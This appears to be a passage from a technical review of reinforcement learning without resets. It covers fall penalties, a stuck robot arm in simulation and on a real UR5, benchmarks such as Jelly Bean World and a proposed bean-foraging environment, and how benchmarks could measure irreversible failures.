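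*An Empirical Study* subtracted 10 from the reward for each fall. With SAC, a humanoid robot trained on the continuing task earned 8.0 per step, compared with 6.2 for one trained in episodes, but it fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps instead of once or twice. The penalties lowered its reward by only 0.16 per step. In a further test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut its falls from 215 to 2, while its reward before penalties stayed at 7.6. In other cases the larger penalty also lowered the reward before penalties, as with the ant, where it dropped from 7.6 to 6.7.

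The penalty for a fall on Hopper thus differs by a factor of 50 between the two studies, and neither study bases it on what a fall would do to a real machine. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it means that whether an agent learns to avoid falling depends on a number the designer chose. Under average reward, no one-time penalty can represent a fall that permanently disables the robot.

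*An Empirical Study* also let the agent decide when to ask for a reset. A fallen robot then stayed down until it asked for one, so the agent had to learn which positions it couldn't recover from, which automatic resets had made unnecessary. Results were often similar to those with automatic resets and sometimes better, but all four algorithms did considerably worse with the humanoid, where the agents struggled to tell when recovery was impossible.

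### A stuck arm, in simulation and in the laboratory

Farrahi and Mahmood's main experiment removed only the time-based resets. A simulated two-joint arm received a reward of 100 each time its tip came to rest at a target, which then moved. The arm learned the task when it was reset every 50 steps, but without resets it failed or learned far more slowly in most of its ten runs of a million steps each. It often stood still or pressed against the limit of its base joint for long periods, although nothing prevented it from moving away.

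They looked for the cause by changing one part of SAC at a time. An agent following a fixed, randomly chosen value function soon stopped reaching any targets, but it kept reaching them when they replaced the function with a new random one at every step. Exploration had apparently depended on the value estimates changing, and it declined once they settled. Periodically resetting the agent's networks, a common remedy for loss of plasticity, recovered only part of the performance.

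In simulation, either of two changes could make up for the missing resets on this task. One was layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the value network so that its estimates differ less between states. The other made the agent act more randomly whenever its average reward over the last 100 steps was no higher than over the previous 100.

They then tried both on a real UR5 robot arm, which had to point at a ball on a screen to keep it from dropping below a line. Extra randomness, at the setting chosen in simulation, worked without resets. With layer normalization, emergency stops ended the run early every time they tried it. Combining the two also failed. One run per method is weak evidence about which method is better, but the experiment does show that a remedy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. It also shows that even a laboratory experiment "without resets"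 relies on a safety system and on people who can restart it.

### Being stuck and being broken

These studies show that current algorithms perform much worse when they are no longer reset every few hundred steps. They provide much less evidence about permanent damage, since an arm that starts working again once it acts more randomly was never in a trap, and neither was a swimmer that improved when its angles were rewritten.

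The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Extra randomness frees an arm stuck at its joint limit, but it would also make a careful but breakable robot work fast more often and break sooner. Farrahi and Mahmood's rule would be especially harmful here because a robot that always works safely earns exactly 1 per step. Its average never rises, so the rule would keep pushing it to try something else until it broke.

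Some earlier methods try to avoid states the agent can't return from. Meinert and colleagues describe *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 method by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, in which the agent learns a second policy for returning to where it started. The agent doesn't take an action if that policy's value estimate suggests it couldn't get back afterward. This greatly reduces the need for people to step in, but the estimate has to be learned from experience, so the method works best for dangers that resemble situations from which the agent has already struggled to return.

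### Worlds that keep the consequences

A few test environments are designed around a single uninterrupted life. Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell (2020), in *Jelly Bean World*, built an infinite grid in which an agent sees and smells items such as jelly beans and onions, and collects them for reward. The simulator generates new parts of the map as the agent approaches. The agent gets one life in one world, with no separate test phase, and its score is its recent reward per step. If it gets stuck, the score drops to zero and nobody rescues it. (An experimenter can still save the world to a file and load it again, which is useful for repeating results but also makes tuning over whole lives easy.)

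An agent in this world can get stuck by behaving poorly, but nothing in the environment prevents it from recovering. Walls can block its path, but it can walk back out of a dead end. The items it uses up don't come back, but the map never runs out of new ones.

Meinert and colleagues' proposed benchmark builds on that design and makes consequences last longer. The agent has levels of food and water that start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. Any level below zero is subtracted from its reward at every step. It can eat four kinds of bean, whose colors change from region to region:

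- One kind restores 3 units of food.
- One restores water.
- A salty kind restores 10 units of food but drains water 10 steps later.
- A bitter kind only brings a penalty.

The agent can carry one bean at a time, so it can prepare for a salty bean by bringing water along. It also earns a reward of up to 1 per step for standing in a patch of light that slowly moves away. There are no resets, and eaten beans never grow back.

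Every meal is therefore irreversible, and an agent that stays in one place will eventually eat everything there. But it can walk to a region with new beans. Its food and water levels also can't fall below −100, and eating raises them again. At worst, the agent loses 200 per step until it recovers, so starvation is heavily penalized but not permanent. Meinert and colleagues have published the design and a version that people can play, and leave comparing learning agents to future work.

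The tests differ in what gets an agent out of trouble, but most share the same answer on traps:

| Test | What ends a bad situation | Can one mistake permanently lower the best achievable average? |
|---|---|---|
| EARL | The agent, or a reset after up to 400,000 steps | No, the reset undoes it |
| Single-life tasks | The agent, or failure after 200,000 steps | No, by assumption |
| Continuing tasks without resets | The agent | No, by choice of tasks |
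| Continuing tasks with falls | An automatic reset, at a price | No |
| Jelly Bean World | The agent | No, in its basic form |
| AgarCL, a game with opponents | The agent returns to the game after dying | No |
| Proposed bean benchmark | The agent | No, by its resource rules |
| Lifelong Hopper | Nothing, if the robot can't stand up | Apparently yes |

The exception is work by Kevin Lu and colleagues, which Meinert and colleagues also review. Their hopper has to keep adjusting to new target speeds without resets, so its physical state carries over from one speed to the next. If it is like the standard hopper, it can't get up after a fall. Their agent plans with a learned model to avoid states it can't recover from, and it starts with a set of recorded transitions and the reward function. According to Meinert and colleagues, the comparisons measure whether learned skills make its planning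 more reliable, which is different from measuring how often an agent gets permanently stuck.

Sharma and colleagues worked out how a benchmark could include irreversible states, although EARL doesn't use the idea. The agent has a budget for human help, each rescue uses part of it, and training ends permanently when the budget runs out. With a budget of 300 and 100 used per rescue, a robot could recover from two breakdowns, and the third would end training. With a budget below 100, the first breakdown would end it.

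Such a test would need more runs than researchers normally use. Suppose an algorithm has a 5% chance of ruining itself in each run. With ten runs, the number in most of these studies, researchers would see no such failure about 60% of the time. They would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
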